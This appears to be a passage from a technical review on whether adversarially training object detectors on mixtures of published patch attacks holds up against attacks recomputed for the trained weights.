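The min-max objective minimises the loss for the worst change within the budget, while training on a list of attacks minimises the average loss over that list. A low average doesn't limit how high the loss can be for an attack that isn't on the list. If the developer also generates the attacked images once and reuses them, the detector never trains on attacks aimed at its weights as they change during training.

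IPG used a fixed set of patches, and Winter and colleagues apparently prepared their attacked images in advance. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image on one graphics card, so recomputing it for the roughly 5,000 VOC training images would take about two and a half days per training pass.

The attacks in the benchmark were probably not adapted to the trained detectors either. Winter and colleagues tested the trained detectors on the same set of attacks as the undefended ones, and several trained detectors scored slightly higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The detector trained on the best mixture scored 73.0 on clean images and 73.7 under a weaker version of CAA. An attack recomputed for that detector should not improve its accuracy. The benchmark therefore shows that training on a mixture can protect against several known attacks at once, but not that it would stop an attacker who had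 the trained weights.

Phantom Sponges is the best test against an attack with a new goal, because it aims to fabricate objects and neither OSFD nor EBAD does. Training on the best mixture raised the score under this attack by 3.5 points, while training on Phantom Sponges itself raised it by 9.1. LipSSD's gains against unseen attacks were similarly uneven.

When researchers made new patches against the trained detector, most of the protection disappeared. Gittings and colleagues' Faster R-CNN kept 6% of the mAP it had gained against old pixel patches, and the IPG detector kept 7% of its reduction in attack success. Mask R-CNN did better, at 29%. Chiang and colleagues' plain adversarial training, which recomputed its patches throughout, held up better against adaptive attacks, but it may have learned a shortcut, which makes its scores hard to trust. PBCAT, which also recomputed its attacks,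 gave Faster R-CNN real protection against adaptive clothing textures that were not part of its training.

On this evidence, training on a wider mixture of attacks protects detectors against more attacks, but not all. It is useful against attackers who reuse published attacks. Against adaptive attackers, recomputing the attacks as the detector learns appears to matter more than adding more attacks to the mixture. It isn't sufficient, though, because Gittings and colleagues' generator also kept adapting and their detectors still failed. The most useful next test would be to recompute OSFD and EBAD against the detector trained on both, and also to test that detector on a hiding patch that belongs to neither. If its scores stayed near 65 under the recomputed attacks, the case for mixtures would be stronger than it is now.
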